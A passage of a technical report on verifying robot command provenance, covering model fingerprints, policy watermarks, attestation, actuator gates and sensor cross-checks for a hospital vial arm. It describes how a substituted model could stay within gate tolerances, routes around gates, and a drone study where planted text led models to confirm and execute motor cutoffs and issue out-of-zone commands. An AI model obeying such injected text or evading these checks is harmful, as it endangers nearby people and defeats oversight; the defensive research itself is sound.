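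Some methods compare the values a model computes internally instead of its output. With *TOPLOC*, the provider stores a compact fingerprint of these values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and a verifier reruns the model to check it. In its tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out, a matching fingerprint shows only that the output is consistent with a run of the model, not that the model generated it. A dishonest server could run the approved vial policy on the current images to obtain a valid fingerprint, then send the arm another model's actions. The gate therefore has to compare the actions themselves.

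### What a substitute could do within the tolerance

Suppose ε is 0.1 mm per action. A substituted model could shift every action 0.1 mm to the right and end a chunk of 50 actions 5 mm off course. Both servers then receive the arm's actual position. The approved policy steers back, and the substitute has to stay within 0.1 mm per action of that correction, so the error can't keep growing unchecked. The substitute could never move a vial from tray 3 to tray 7, 600 mm away, but a 5 mm error might be enough to catch a vial on the rim of its slot.

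The gate could also limit the sum of the differences over a chunk, for instance to 1 mm. Rounding errors tend to point in different directions and largely cancel out, while a deliberate push to one side adds up.

The gripper needs its own rule because it is either open or closed. If the policy's output is close to the threshold between the two, rounding could make one server open the gripper one action earlier than the other. The gate could allow a difference of one action (a fiftieth of a second) while the gripper is above the correct slot. No one appears to have measured how much the action chunks from honest VLA servers differ, so the hospital would have to choose its tolerances from its own tests.

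Recomputation can catch an altered copy that deviates too rarely for acceptance tests to detect, because the gate compares every chunk and would stop the first one that exceeds the tolerance. The copy would go unnoticed until then. A mismatch doesn't show which of the two servers is wrong, so the arm would have to stop until someone compared both sets of files with the manifest, or the hospital would need a third server to settle the question.

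### A keyed signal in the starting noise

A developer can also hide a mark in the policy's random noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, designed such a mark to catch companies that resell a robot policy without permission. For selected chunks, the program that runs the policy replaces the ordinary starting noise z with

z′ = √(1 − β²) · z + β · r,

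where r is noise generated from a secret key and β sets the strength of the mark. If z and r are independent and each has a variance of 1, z′ has a variance of (1 − β²) + β² = 1. Without the key, it looks like ordinary noise. The researchers used β = 1, so the keyed noise replaced the ordinary noise completely, but only in up to five chunks per run. Success rates changed by between −4 and +7 percentage points.

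To find the mark, the developer records the actions the robot executes and searches for the starting noise that would make the original model produce them. If the recovered noise resembles r, the robot probably used the key. The developer makes the same comparison with 32 wrong keys to see how much resemblance arises by chance, then adds the scores from several runs. For π0.5 on one set of simulated tasks, the total over 16 runs averaged 38.6 with the right key, and only one wrong key in a thousand reached 11.8.

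Single runs gave weaker evidence for this policy, with an AUROC of 0.90 on single-arm tasks and 0.85 on two-arm tasks. With 16 runs, the method detected every marked group at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. It also did so for a second policy, LingBot-VA, though the actual false-alarm rate for that policy on two-arm tasks was 2.4%.

The method needs too much motion to act as a gate. Sixteen of the single-arm runs with π0.5 contain about 4,250 actions in total, which the vial arm would take 85 seconds to perform. If a run corresponds to one placement, the arm would have placed 16 vials before the evidence was reliable.

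### Planted responses

Sun and colleagues put their watermark in the model's weights. They train the model on images that contain a faint hidden pattern, which leaves a trace in how it processes images. To look for the trace, an auditor replaces the part of the model that passes image features to the language network and the part that outputs actions. The second replacement instead outputs a probability that the model carries the watermark.

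Across three policies, the detector's probability that a model carried the mark averaged at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones. The researchers ran 50 trials per task and took ten readings in each. Both replacement parts matter, because when the researchers replaced only the output part, the detector gave an unmarked model a 98% probability of carrying the mark.

This audit doesn't require the arm to move, but it can't check the action chunks sent to a working arm, because the part of the model that outputs actions is missing during the test. It also depends on the server's cooperation. An intruder could present the approved model to the auditor and run the substitute at other times.

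### Whether a missing mark indicates a substitute

Both marks are meant to show that a suspicious robot runs a copied policy. The hospital has the opposite question: if its own arm stops showing the mark, has someone replaced the policy? The strength of that evidence depends on the ratio

P(no mark found | another model) / P(no mark found | approved model).

In tests by Liu and colleagues, 16 runs were always enough to find the mark when the actions were unprocessed, so a missing mark would be strong evidence of a substitute. But smoothing the actions weakens the mark, and a robot's controller may smooth them for ordinary reasons. With moderate smoothing of π0.5's single-arm actions, the method found only 69% of the marks, so a missing mark would be only about 3 times as likely with a substitute as with the marked model (0.99/0.31). With the strongest smoothing, it found 2%, and a missing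 mark would be almost equally likely with either (0.99/0.98). The robot still completed about 95% of its tasks, so people might not notice a problem with the arm.

Even without any smoothing, this mark would be absent if the technician ran the approved policy on a laptop with ordinary noise, although the weights would be correct.

A mark that is still present is even less reassuring, because the developers designed both marks to survive changes to the model. After Liu and colleagues retrained their policies with adapters, 16 runs still revealed every mark. Sun and colleagues' mark survived further training, compression to 4 bits and an attempt to remove it, with the detector's confidence close to 100% each time. This persistence is useful against a thief who modifies a stolen policy, but in the hospital's case an intruder could retrain the approved policy to swap two trays and leave the mark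 in place, whereas a hash would reveal the change immediately.

A missing mark could therefore prompt the hospital to compare the policy's files with the manifest, but neither mark can replace that comparison.

### How ready these methods are

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. The ratings concern commercial AI providers and not robots, and the evidence from those providers dates from 22 May 2026. Three of them bear on command provenance:

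| Method | Rating | Approximate time to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | Near-term | 2 to 3 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | 5 to 10 years |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | 5 to 10 years |

Ansari argues that TEE attestation is waiting on providers' product decisions, not on missing technology. The server prototypes by Chantasantitam and colleagues and by Duddu and colleagues support this, since their delays are short. The rating is probably too optimistic for a policy that runs on the robot itself, because the Jetson Thor seems to lack a TEE that covers its graphics processor.

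Ansari reports that zero-knowledge proofs have been demonstrated on small models but cost far too much to be commercially viable for the largest ones. The November results make this partly out of date. FlashProve handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Occasional audits therefore look feasible much sooner than the rating implies. The rating still fits a robot that has to wait for each proof, because proving takes about a minute and would have to be more than sixty times faster to fit within one chunk.

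Each output's certificate would tie it to the input, the weights and the TEE, much like the signed chunk in the attestation protocol. The prototype by Duddu and colleagues already does most of this on a server, so a "near-term" rating would be defensible for servers. Ansari chooses the more cautious rating when in doubt. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods, giving the same rating as Ansari on five and a more cautious one on the other two.

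Recomputation and watermarks are not among the 20. Recomputation would probably count as near-term under Ansari's definitions. It needs only ordinary servers and a shared seed, but someone still has to build it for a robot and measure the tolerance.

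## The gate in front of the actuators: placement, delay and refusal

Signatures, attestation reports and recomputed chunks are only evidence about a command, so the actuator gate has to refuse commands that lack this evidence. This works only if every command passes through the gate and nothing can change a command after the gate has checked it.

### Routes around the gate

The vial arm can receive movement commands in chunks from the server, from a technician's handheld panel, or from a maintenance laptop connected directly to the controller. If the gate sits on the cable from the server, only the chunks pass through it, so an intruder who gets into the laptop can move the arm without forging a signature.

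Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, connected language models to drones through a server that checks each command before passing it to the drone's autopilot. In one simulated mission, they told eleven models to fly to a point 50 km away, far outside the permitted zone. Each model made five attempts on each of two autopilots, for a total of 110 core trials. The models declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server refused it every time. Through an older server without this check, drones left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

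The server applied the same rules to every model without needing to identify which one was flying. But its record covers only commands that went through it. The autopilot also accepts MAVLink messages from other programs, such as a second ground station, which bypass the server. Ramos Silva and Burke used a private encrypted network to keep outsiders away, but a compromised computer inside that network could still send commands directly to the drone. MAVLink signatures would reduce this risk if only the server held the key.

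Ground robots can have the same gap. *runtime_integrity*, a project for ROS 2, reads velocity commands from the channel /cmd_vel and republishes them on /safe_cmd_vel, which the motor driver reads. With ROS 2's default settings, another program could publish directly on /safe_cmd_vel and skip the check. SROS 2 permissions can reserve that channel for the gate.

The gate also has to be separate from the software it checks. According to the announcement of *OpenRAL*, a software framework for robots, safety code usually runs inside the same process that can crash. There, an intruder who replaces the policy may be able to alter the gate too. For the vial arm, a better place is a small separate computer in the controller's locked cabinet, wired so that the server, the panel and the laptop can reach the controller only through it.

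The gate needs some exceptions. A technician repairing the arm has to move it without the policy, so the gate could have a key switch for manual control at low speed and log each use. An emergency stop should bypass the gate. In the drone study, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors through the autopilot, whatever the server or the model was doing.

### Changes between the check and the motors

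The gate should copy each chunk into its own memory before checking the signature. Otherwise, any software that can write to the memory holding the chunk can alter an action after the check and before the arm executes it. The cable from the gate to the motor drives also needs protection, because basic CAN and EtherCAT messages carry no proof of their sender. The simplest solution is to keep the cable short and inside the locked cabinet.

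Legitimate software also changes commands. A safety filter may replace an action with the nearest permitted one, and interpolation turns each action into 20 targets for the controller. If either happened before the signature check, the numbers would no longer match the signature. The gate and the controller should therefore work in this order:

1. Check the signature on the original 50 actions.
2. Compare the actions with the mission the pharmacist signed.
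3. Apply the safety filter and interpolate.
4. Check the final targets against the speed cap and the other limits.

The signature no longer protects the numbers after the first step, so every later step must run where the server's administrators cannot change it. For example, an interpolation program on an ordinary computer could turn an approved movement to tray 3 into a movement to tray 7.

Alternatively, the loader in the server's TEE could do the interpolation and sign all 1,000 targets as one message. With seven four-byte numbers per target, the message would grow from 1,400 to 28,000 bytes, which a wired network can easily carry. But the filter would still have to run after the check, because it needs the arm's current position.

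### One signature per chunk or per target

The vial arm's policy produces about one chunk per second, while its controller takes 1,000 targets per second. The gate could check a signature on each chunk or on each target. These published times for related operations show how much the choice matters:

| Operation | Time | Load at one per second | Load at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature with a key in a server's TEE | 0.1 ms | 0.01% | 10% |
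| Post-quantum signature | 0.785 ms | 0.08% | 79% |
| Switch into a TEE, simulated small controller | 2 ms | 0.2% | impossible |
| Switch into a TEE, Raspberry Pi 3 with Linux | 66 ms | 6.6% | impossible |

The first time comes from measurements by Duddu and colleagues, and the second from the IETF's *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), an Internet-Draft for AI services that uses a signature designed to resist quantum computers. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, measured the two switching times on Arm processors.

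Both signature times are for creating signatures, but the gate has to check them, which can be several times slower or faster depending on the format. A small, cheap chip would also be slower than a server. But even if a check took 10 ms, a hundred times the first figure, checking one signature per chunk would use only 1% of the gate's time. Checking one per target would be impossible at that speed, because a new target arrives every millisecond.

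Signing each target would add little protection, because the loader would compute all 1,000 targets from the same chunk and one signature could cover them.

### How far the arm moves on one check

Each chunk needs a deadline for starting execution. The vial arm normally receives a chunk 86 ms after it sends its images, so a deadline 150 ms after sending them would leave some room for network delays.

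If the arm keeps moving while the policy computes, it may no longer be where the images showed it when it starts the new chunk. At the speed cap of 0.25 m/s, the difference could be up to 3.75 cm with a deadline of 150 ms, or 15 cm if each chunk stayed valid for 600 ms. An arm that stands still while it waits avoids this error, but people nearby keep moving. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 22 cm in 150 ms and 90 cm in 600 ms.

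Once the chunk starts, it runs for a second and can move the arm 25 cm without another check. Conditions can change in that time, including whether the movement is still approved. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) discusses the same problem for software agents that release code or prescribe drugs. Its system puts an expiry on each piece of evidence, which limits the time between check and action but doesn't eliminate it. For facts that can change abruptly, the paper recommends a very short expiry or another check immediately before the action.

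The gate can do this with little computation. It checks the signature once per chunk, then tests simpler conditions before each of the 50 actions, such as whether the mission token has expired or the hospital has revoked the policy. If a revocation arrives 0.3 seconds into a chunk, the arm moves at most another 5 mm before the gate refuses the next action. If the arm brakes at 1 m/s², it needs another 3.1 cm to stop. Without the repeated test, it would keep moving for the remaining 0.7 seconds and travel up to 17.5 cm.

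### Checking a random subset

Some controllers are too slow to check every command. In 2023, Hasan and Mohan proposed SCATE, which checks a random subset of commands inside a trusted execution environment. In one of their examples, a small rover's control program issues four commands every 200 ms. Checking all four would take 261 ms, so SCATE checks two.

The choice of which commands to check has to be random because an attacker would otherwise learn which ones go unchecked. SCATE uses game theory to calculate the probability of checking each command, treating the designer and the attacker as opponents. It checks the commands that the designer considers most important more often than the others.

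Hasan and Mohan ran 1,000 simulated attacks on each of four machines. They measured how many control cycles passed before SCATE detected the false command. Multiplying by the length of a cycle gives these delays:

| Machine | Commands checked per cycle | Average delay | Delay in the slowest 1% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 of 4 | 0.2 s | 0.6 s or more |
| Drone flight controller | 2 of 5 | 0.4 s | 1.6 s or more |
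| Robot arm | 2 of 4 | 0.75 s | 3.0 s or more |
| Syringe pump | 3 of 7 | 0.6 s | 2.4 s or more |

SCATE used 30% to 47% less processor time than checking every command, and it met deadlines that full checking missed. Because it checks only a sample, false commands reach the motors until SCATE samples one. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s could travel 75 cm in three seconds.

Hasan and Mohan argue that physical inertia makes such delays tolerable, since a drone doesn't lose all its height the moment its propellers stop. This is reasonable at the average delay, since a drone with no lift falls about 0.8 m in 0.4 seconds, but in 1.6 seconds it falls 12.6 m. Inertia also doesn't help when one command is enough to cause harm, such as opening a gripper or injecting a dose. If the gate checks two of five commands at random, a single false one has a 60% chance of getting through.

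SCATE checked whether values such as speeds and angles were acceptable, but not which model had computed them. Checking only a sample of chunks would quickly catch a permanently substituted model, because none of its chunks would have a valid signature. But the vial arm doesn't need sampling, because checking every chunk takes so little time. For future work, Hasan and Mohan suggest collecting several commands and checking them together, which a signature over a whole chunk makes possible.

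### What the machine does after a refusal

When the gate refuses a chunk, the machine still needs a safe fallback. The vial arm should stop and keep its gripper closed. Cutting all power is riskier because some grippers open without power and would drop the vial.

A drone can't safely cut its motors in flight. From a height of 20 m, it would fall for two seconds and hit the ground at about 20 m/s. In Ramos Silva and Burke's design, the server therefore refuses the command while the autopilot keeps flying. In a test with a real drone, a script sent it a command to fly to a point 30 m outside the permitted zone. The server refused the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally.

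This worked because the language model only chose destinations, while the autopilot stabilised the drone hundreds of times per second. A drone whose learned policy sets the motor speeds directly would need a second controller that can take over, and so would a humanoid like Figure's, where a neural network computes the actuator commands. If the gate refused those commands and had none to send in their place, the robot could fall on someone.

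Ramos Silva and Burke compare their server with ASTM F3269, an aviation standard in which a safety monitor hands control to a recovery function. Their server mostly refuses commands instead. Refusal alone is not enough if the problem persists, because a hovering drone eventually runs out of battery. A sensible sequence would be to hover briefly, then return home or land.

The server always leaves recovery commands available, so a model can order the drone to land or return any number of times without confirmation. If the server's data about the drone is out of date, it refuses commands that start a movement but still allows those that bring the drone back.

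A refusal can also include a reason. The server tells the model which rule the command broke and how to fix it. The server refused at least one command in 27 routine core trials, and the model still completed the mission in 22 of them.

A gate has no universal stop command to send. In the forum thread *Stop “Ghost Commands” on Bad Wi-Fi*, a developer presented a guard for the velocity commands of ground robots. After a reader pointed out that the stop command has to suit the vehicle, the developer changed the guard so that it only observes. RCAN, an open protocol for robot messages, requires a safe stop whenever the network fails, but each manufacturer would have to define a safe stop for its machine.

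The fallback must work without a fresh attestation, since a failed attestation may have triggered it. Anyone who can cause refusals can also trigger the fallback. If a drone's fallback is always to land where it is, an attacker could jam its network and bring it down on a road.

### The Command Authority Envelope

Power stations, waterworks and factories face the same question when software agents start to control equipment. Morrison (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, an Internet-Draft from July, proposes that each command from an agent carry a signed Command Authority Envelope. It has five parts:

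1. The identity of the agent, which the recipient can verify independently.
2. The person or organisation the agent acts for.
3. That party's consent, which names the equipment and the type of action, has an expiry, and can be withdrawn at any time.
4. A receipt for a human decision about this particular action, if the action is risky enough.
5. A permanent record that lets investigators trace the action afterwards.

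A checkpoint on the way to the equipment evaluates the envelope. It refuses the command if a required part is missing, expired, withdrawn or impossible to verify. The requirements depend on the risk class:

| Class | Example | Required parts |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reading a temperature | Agent and record, if the operator requires an envelope at all |
| Adjust | Changing a setting within a range that other safeguards enforce | Agent, responsible party, consent and record |
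| State-change | Opening a circuit breaker | All five |

The plant's operator assigns each action to a class. Placing a vial within the arm's normal limits would probably count as an adjustment, and switching off the speed cap as a state change. If the hospital put every chunk in the highest class, someone would have to approve about 28,800 chunks per shift.

The envelope, like a signed chunk, identifies the model only if the signing key belongs to an attested loader. Morrison also warns that a compromised agent can do anything its consent covers.

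The human receipt has to come through a channel the agent can't use, because planted text can get the agent to confirm a dangerous command itself. In the drone study, the server asked the model to confirm such commands by sending back a one-time code. When the researchers planted text telling the model to cut the motors, one model, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off, returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials. The simulated drone was on the ground with its motors disarmed, but the confirmation step had still failed. Ramos Silva and Burke suggest a button that only the human operator can press.

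Morrison's firmest rule is that no part of the envelope may delay or block a safety function. An emergency shutdown or a protective relay must work even when every network and server is down. For the vial arm, this means wiring the emergency stop directly to the motor drives, so that if someone's hand is caught in the gripper, the stop works without waiting for the gate to find a valid certificate.

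The exemption has to depend on what a command does, not on its name, or an attacker can get a dangerous command past the gate by calling it an emergency stop. In the drone study, the server's emergency stop had several modes, including landing and cutting the motors, and at first none of them needed confirmation. In one trial with the planted text, GPT-5.2 used the emergency stop to cut the motors. The drone was again on the ground, and the researchers have since added a confirmation for that mode.

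No compatible implementations of the envelope existed when Morrison published this version. The draft leaves open how common industrial protocols would carry the envelope, and Morrison invites engineers with experience of such systems to help.

### Availability against authentication

Industrial operators often worry more about a valid command that fails to arrive than about a false one that gets through. If a circuit breaker doesn't open in time, equipment can burn. Citing February 2026 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, MeriTalk reports that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than two decades, but many operators still use versions without basic authentication. CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026).

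Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* gives fear of disruption as a major reason for the slow adoption. Some protective messages in electricity networks must arrive within 3 ms, and operators worried that signing would take too long on weak processors. The worry is reasonable, because a signature that takes 0.785 ms would use about a quarter of the 3 ms, and a 2 ms switch into a TEE would use two-thirds. The vial arm has far more time, so this objection hardly applies to it.

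Leaving out authentication doesn't guarantee availability either, because an attacker who can impersonate a device can shut down a plant with one false command. The operators' argument is strongest for fast protective functions, which Morrison exempts, and weaker for ordinary commands.

But as Morrison acknowledges, a gate gives attackers a new way to stop a machine, because they only have to make the gate refuse commands. If the checkpoint needs an online list of withdrawn consents, an attacker can block access to the list and make every command fail. The draft therefore requires that checkpoints can verify envelopes offline with stored data, and that operators state how old this data may be. The trade-off is the same as for the hospital's list of revoked manifests.

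An attacker could also flood the gate with false chunks. At 0.1 ms per signature check, 10,000 chunks per second would occupy it completely. At about 1,500 bytes per chunk, that is 120 megabits per second, which an ordinary office network can easily carry. The gate can first reject chunks with the wrong robot name or counter value, which takes almost no time. A fast message authentication code would then catch most of the rest before the slower signature check. A separate cable between the server and the gate would keep most attackers out.

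Accidental refusals are less serious if the machine can try again. Suppose 1% of the vial arm's chunks miss their 150 ms deadline, causing 288 refusals per shift. If a technician had to restart the arm after each one, the hospital would soon switch the gate off. But if the arm stands still and requests a new chunk, each refusal adds a delay of roughly 86 ms, or about 25 seconds per shift in total.

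How strict a gate should be depends on what happens when the machine stops. The pharmacist can place vials by hand for an hour, so the hospital's gate can refuse commands whenever the evidence is incomplete. Other equipment may need emergency access when the normal checks fail. The OPC Foundation's *Authentication in the OT-Environment* lists emergency access as a requirement for industrial authentication. A sealed physical key that triggers an alarm would provide it without creating a permanent bypass.

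### What RLSOK and robot-md-gateway check

Two open-source projects are building gates for robots. Neither lists a check of the running model's weights among its functions.

RLSOK is based on the observation that software can keep running after someone has withdrawn its approval. Its developer explains in the forum thread *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?* that, just before a command goes out, RLSOK compares the release, the robot, the controller's configuration and the current approval with what someone approved earlier. An early commenter complained that the project's website and code did not make clear what it does.

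The developer then described a test with simulated hardware. He approved a set-up with one controller for five joints, and RLSOK reported that it would allow a command. After he replaced the controller with another for the same joints, RLSOK reported that it would block the same command. This did test substitution, but he replaced the controller, not the model.

A check of the release might cover the model if the release included the weights. But the thread doesn't describe measuring the weights in memory, and the developer notes that the snapshot of the robot's configuration is not authenticated. The current versions are for evaluation only, and they report what they would do without sending or blocking commands.

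OpenCastor's *robot-md-gateway* is meant to be the only route from an AI agent to a robot's motors. Its documentation is blunt about bypasses: if the robot can move without the gateway, "you have a hint" and not an enforcement gateway. It lists these checks:

- A registered key has signed the file that describes the robot.
- The caller has permission for this kind of action.
- The operator's policy allows the requested tool.
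- The model reports enough confidence, and a person has approved the action if necessary.
- The message is not a replay.
- No emergency stop is active.

The documentation marks the last three as planned. According to its status note for version 0.3.0a1, the signature check on the robot's file and the blocking of direct access to the device were also still to come, so the gateway did not yet enforce the rule about bypasses.

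The confidence check would do little against a substituted model, which can report any confidence value. The sample settings in RCAN's *Safety Architecture*, which describes the protocol behind the gateway, require a confidence of at least 0.50 even for an emergency stop. If a model proposed a stop with a confidence of 0.4, the rule as written would block it, which Morrison's exemption is meant to prevent. But the protocol gives priority to the robot's local safety checks, so a physical stop button should still work.

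RCAN comes closer to provenance in two other places. The audit log records the name of the model, but only as a label. RCAN's *Firmware Manifests* requires a hash of the robot's software in every message, and the manufacturer signs the list the hash is based on. The example list contains the robot's runtime software, the firmware of an AI chip and a code library, but no model weights. A manufacturer could add the weights, but the robot would still be reporting its own hash.

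The message signatures identify only the robot, because ROBOT.md, the part of the project that describes and registers robots, creates one key pair per robot. The developers have not yet published how long these signatures take on a Raspberry Pi 5. The project is at an early stage, and ROBOT.md's page *Wire any robot to Claude* shows one registered robot.

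## False sensor data and motion that departs from the command

An attested chunk is evidence about the middle of a chain that begins at the cameras and ends at the gripper. Each end of the chain needs its own evidence. Input authenticity means that the policy's inputs match what working sensors would record of the real scene at that moment. Motion integrity means that the machine's movement stays close to the approved command:

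|q_i(t) − q*_i(t)| ≤ ε for every joint i and time t,

where q* is the commanded joint angle, q is the actual one and ε is a tolerance. The gripper also has to open and close at the commanded times.

Suppose a technician swapped trays 3 and 7 this morning, and someone has tampered with the camera's connection so that the vial arm receives yesterday's images. The approved policy uses those images to locate tray 3 and carries vial A to its old position, where tray 7 now stands. The arm hashed the old images before sending them to the server, so the input hash in the signed chunk matches the gate's record.

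Now suppose the images are correct and the approved policy computes the right path to tray 3, but someone has altered the arm's controller to open the gripper half a second early. At 0.2 m/s, the gripper is still 10 cm from the tray, so the vial falls on the table.

### What a signed camera image proves

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model for robots controlled by language models, describes a robot whose camera images arrive without individual authentication or signed timestamps. After an accident, investigators could not trace an unsafe movement to a particular image.

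A camera with a key in its hardware could sign each image together with the time and a counter, which would let the arm reject old images. But the signature shows only which camera took the picture and when, not whether the scene was real. C2PA (2025), a coalition that publishes a standard for recording the origin of media, defines provenance as facts about the history of a piece of content. By that definition, a picture of a television screen can have accurate provenance even if the scene on the screen is fake.

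In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) call this a recapture attack. They showed 43 people 16 photos, half of them taken of a television screen. The participants knew some were recaptures but classified only 50.15% correctly, about the same as guessing.

Scoop detects recaptures by comparing measured depth with apparent depth. A sensor in the camera times reflected light to measure the distance to each surface, and a neural network estimates depth from the ordinary photo. Scoop marks a region as suspicious if it looks deep in the photo but the sensor measures it as flat. In tests with televisions, projections and cardboard cutouts, it detected 94.81% of recaptures with an iPhone and 74.03% with a Samsung phone, whose depth sensor worked less well with reflections.

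The reported false-alarm rates are 17.78% for the Samsung and 0.02% for the iPhone. The iPhone's rate is puzzling, because one false alarm among the 44 ordinary scenes would already be 2.3%. Perhaps 0.02 is a fraction and the rate is about 2%. An arm that sends 28,800 sets of images per shift would have about 6 false alarms at 0.02% and nearly 600 at 2%.

Scoop is also too slow to check every image. In a magazine version of the paper, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2026) report that their unoptimised code took 69 seconds on average to analyse an iPhone photo. At that speed, the hospital could check about 415 images per shift.

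Some deceptions don't need a screen. Someone could stick a printed "3" over the number on tray 7. The camera would sign an accurate image of the label, and Scoop wouldn't flag it because it is as flat as it looks. Liu and colleagues give the similar example of a digitally altered contract. They also exclude 3D-printed models, whose real depth matches their apparent depth.

### Independent sensors and physical cross-checks

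Shen, Geng and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* that authenticated sensor messages from a ROS 2 robot may not reflect what its arm actually did, even with SROS 2 switched on. They recommend that a trusted component at the sensor sign each reading, together with a counter value, as soon as the reading is taken. Other software on the robot could then neither invent a reading nor replay an old one.

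Their finding assumes that the verifier has no independent sensor watching the robot. In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) added one by mounting a camera above a robot arm, outside the controller's authority. They cite Stuxnet as an example of the deception the camera is meant to expose. This malware changed the commands of industrial controllers while it replayed normal sensor readings to the operators.

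ViSTR-GP separates the robot arm from the background in each video frame, estimates the joint angles from the arm's outline, and compares them with the angles the controller reports. A statistical model fitted to normal operation determines how large a difference is suspicious. The researchers tested ViSTR-GP on a real robotic assembly line by replaying normal readings while the arm's tool deviated from its path by less than a centimetre. It raised alarms earlier and more often than the three methods they compared it with.

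The method needs only a fixed camera, not examples of attacks. However, the researchers fitted it to repeated production cycles. A learned policy varies its path, so the hospital would probably need much more varied video to fit the method to the vial arm.

Room lighting can help show where and when a camera recorded a video. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes LED lamps that alternate between two mixtures of colours at 15 frames per second. People can't see the change, but ordinary cameras record it. If the pharmacy's lamps followed a secret pattern that changed every day, yesterday's video would contain the wrong pattern. The printed "3" would still go undetected, because the same lamps would light it.

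Another option is to check whether the inputs are consistent with each other. *ActFovea* (2026) uses the arm's geometry and recent actions to predict how the view from a VLA model's camera should change. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the camera may be repeating an old frame. This check would catch a frozen image, but perhaps not an earlier recording of the arm making the same movement.

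The hospital could also add a barcode reader and a scale under each tray. Suppose it checks every placement with the camera, the reader and the scale, and each raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others. If any single alarm stops the arm, it stops unnecessarily in

1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%

of placements, or 6 times a day at 200 placements. If two alarms are necessary, the rate falls to

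3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%,

or about once in 17 days. But an intruder then has to fool only two of the three checks to avoid a stop.

*PIER* (2026) proposes a checkpoint for robot actions that can let the robot proceed, stop it safely, or take a middle course and have it look again. The vial arm could look again after a single alarm, which would clear up many random errors but wouldn't help if the sensor kept returning the same false reading. *PIER* also warns that additional sensors can introduce new failures, since their readings may be missing, out of date or falsely reassuring.

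### From the controller's program to the arm's motion

Attestation of a machine's actions began with the software that controls it. *PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) attests programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run much industrial machinery and typically lack hardware for attestation. It measures the controller's memory and uses the result to make small changes in the order of the machine's operations. These changes don't affect the work but leave a distinctive trace in the sensor readings, which a remote verifier can check. On a real controller driving a robot arm, PAtt detected the tested attacks with 97% accuracy.

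The vial arm could use a similar idea, with a fresh nonce and the controller's memory determining the order in which it places its ten vials in their trays. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so an altered controller that could only guess would almost certainly choose the wrong one. Extending this to the policy's weights would be less reliable, because a server with spare storage could run a substituted model and compute the order from a clean copy of the approved file.

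*ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), inspired by aircraft flight recorders, extended attestation to a whole mission. It records the order in which the program's instructions run (control flow), how important values pass between them (data flow), and the timing. A verifier checks the signed log for departures from the expected behaviour, often after the mission.

Recording every control-flow event takes too long. The drone software in ARI's evaluation produced more than 3.1 million such events per second, and a straightforward adaptation of earlier methods added 522% to its running time, enough to stop the drone from flying. ARI divides the program into isolated compartments and records details only in the critical ones. With the drone's attitude controller in a critical compartment, the overhead fell to 10.7%, and no real-time task missed its deadline.

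*ARTO* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security, August 2026) presents a faster way to detect such tampering. It performs partial checks on the vehicle, stores the results to avoid repeating work, and leaves the full control-flow check to a remote verifier. It stayed within real-time limits on autopilot software for robotic vehicles.

ARI and ARTO attest the program's behaviour, not the movement. ARI can help reveal inconsistent sensor data but can't confirm a sensor attack. A control-flow check would also probably miss a substituted model, because two neural networks with the same structure run almost the same instructions in the same order, and only the numbers differ.

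*TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the same conference, attests the motion itself. It defines trajectory integrity as the conformity of a robot arm's motion to its intended path. TAT represents the task as a graph of timed motion events and uses measurements of events and joints to verify the actual movement. For the vial arm, the graph might require the gripper to close at the centre of the table, reach tray 3 after 2.5 seconds, and only then open. A gripper that opened half a second early would violate the graph, even if every joint followed its path.

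Yao and colleagues built TAT on an open-source arm and tested it by changing various motion settings. TAT added at most 0.14% to the running time (3.5 ms on a 2.5-second movement) and 2.30% to memory use.

### Slow drift and a monitor inside the controller

A compromised controller could switch off or deceive a monitor that runs alongside it. *Janus* (Longari, Jannone and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the monitor in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the same chip. The sensors needed for the check send their data directly to the TEE, so a compromised control program can't change the readings first.

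Janus uses a model of the arm's mass, gravity and motion to estimate how much torque the movement should require. It computes a residual, r, which follows any unexplained torque, τ_K:

dr/dt = K(τ_K − r).

K determines how quickly the residual reacts. If a constant unexplained torque begins at time zero, then

r(t) = τ_K(1 − e^(−Kt)).

Suppose K is 20 per second and the alarm threshold is 5 newton metres (N·m). An unexplained torque of 10 N·m triggers the alarm after about 35 ms, but a torque of 4 N·m never triggers it. A lower threshold would detect the smaller torque, but friction and wear would cause more false alarms.

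Longari and colleagues simulated a two-joint arm and altered its controller in several ways. With the plain residual, they measured how far the arm strayed from its path before the alarm, or over the whole run if there was no alarm:

| Error in the position signal | Straight line | Triangle | Square | S-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and fixed | 0.21 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.21 mm |
| Slower drift | 139.90 mm, missed | 53.51 mm, missed | 26.63 mm | 89.48 mm, missed |
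| Faster drift | 280.80 mm, missed | 108.20 mm, missed | 0.26 mm | 0.26 mm |

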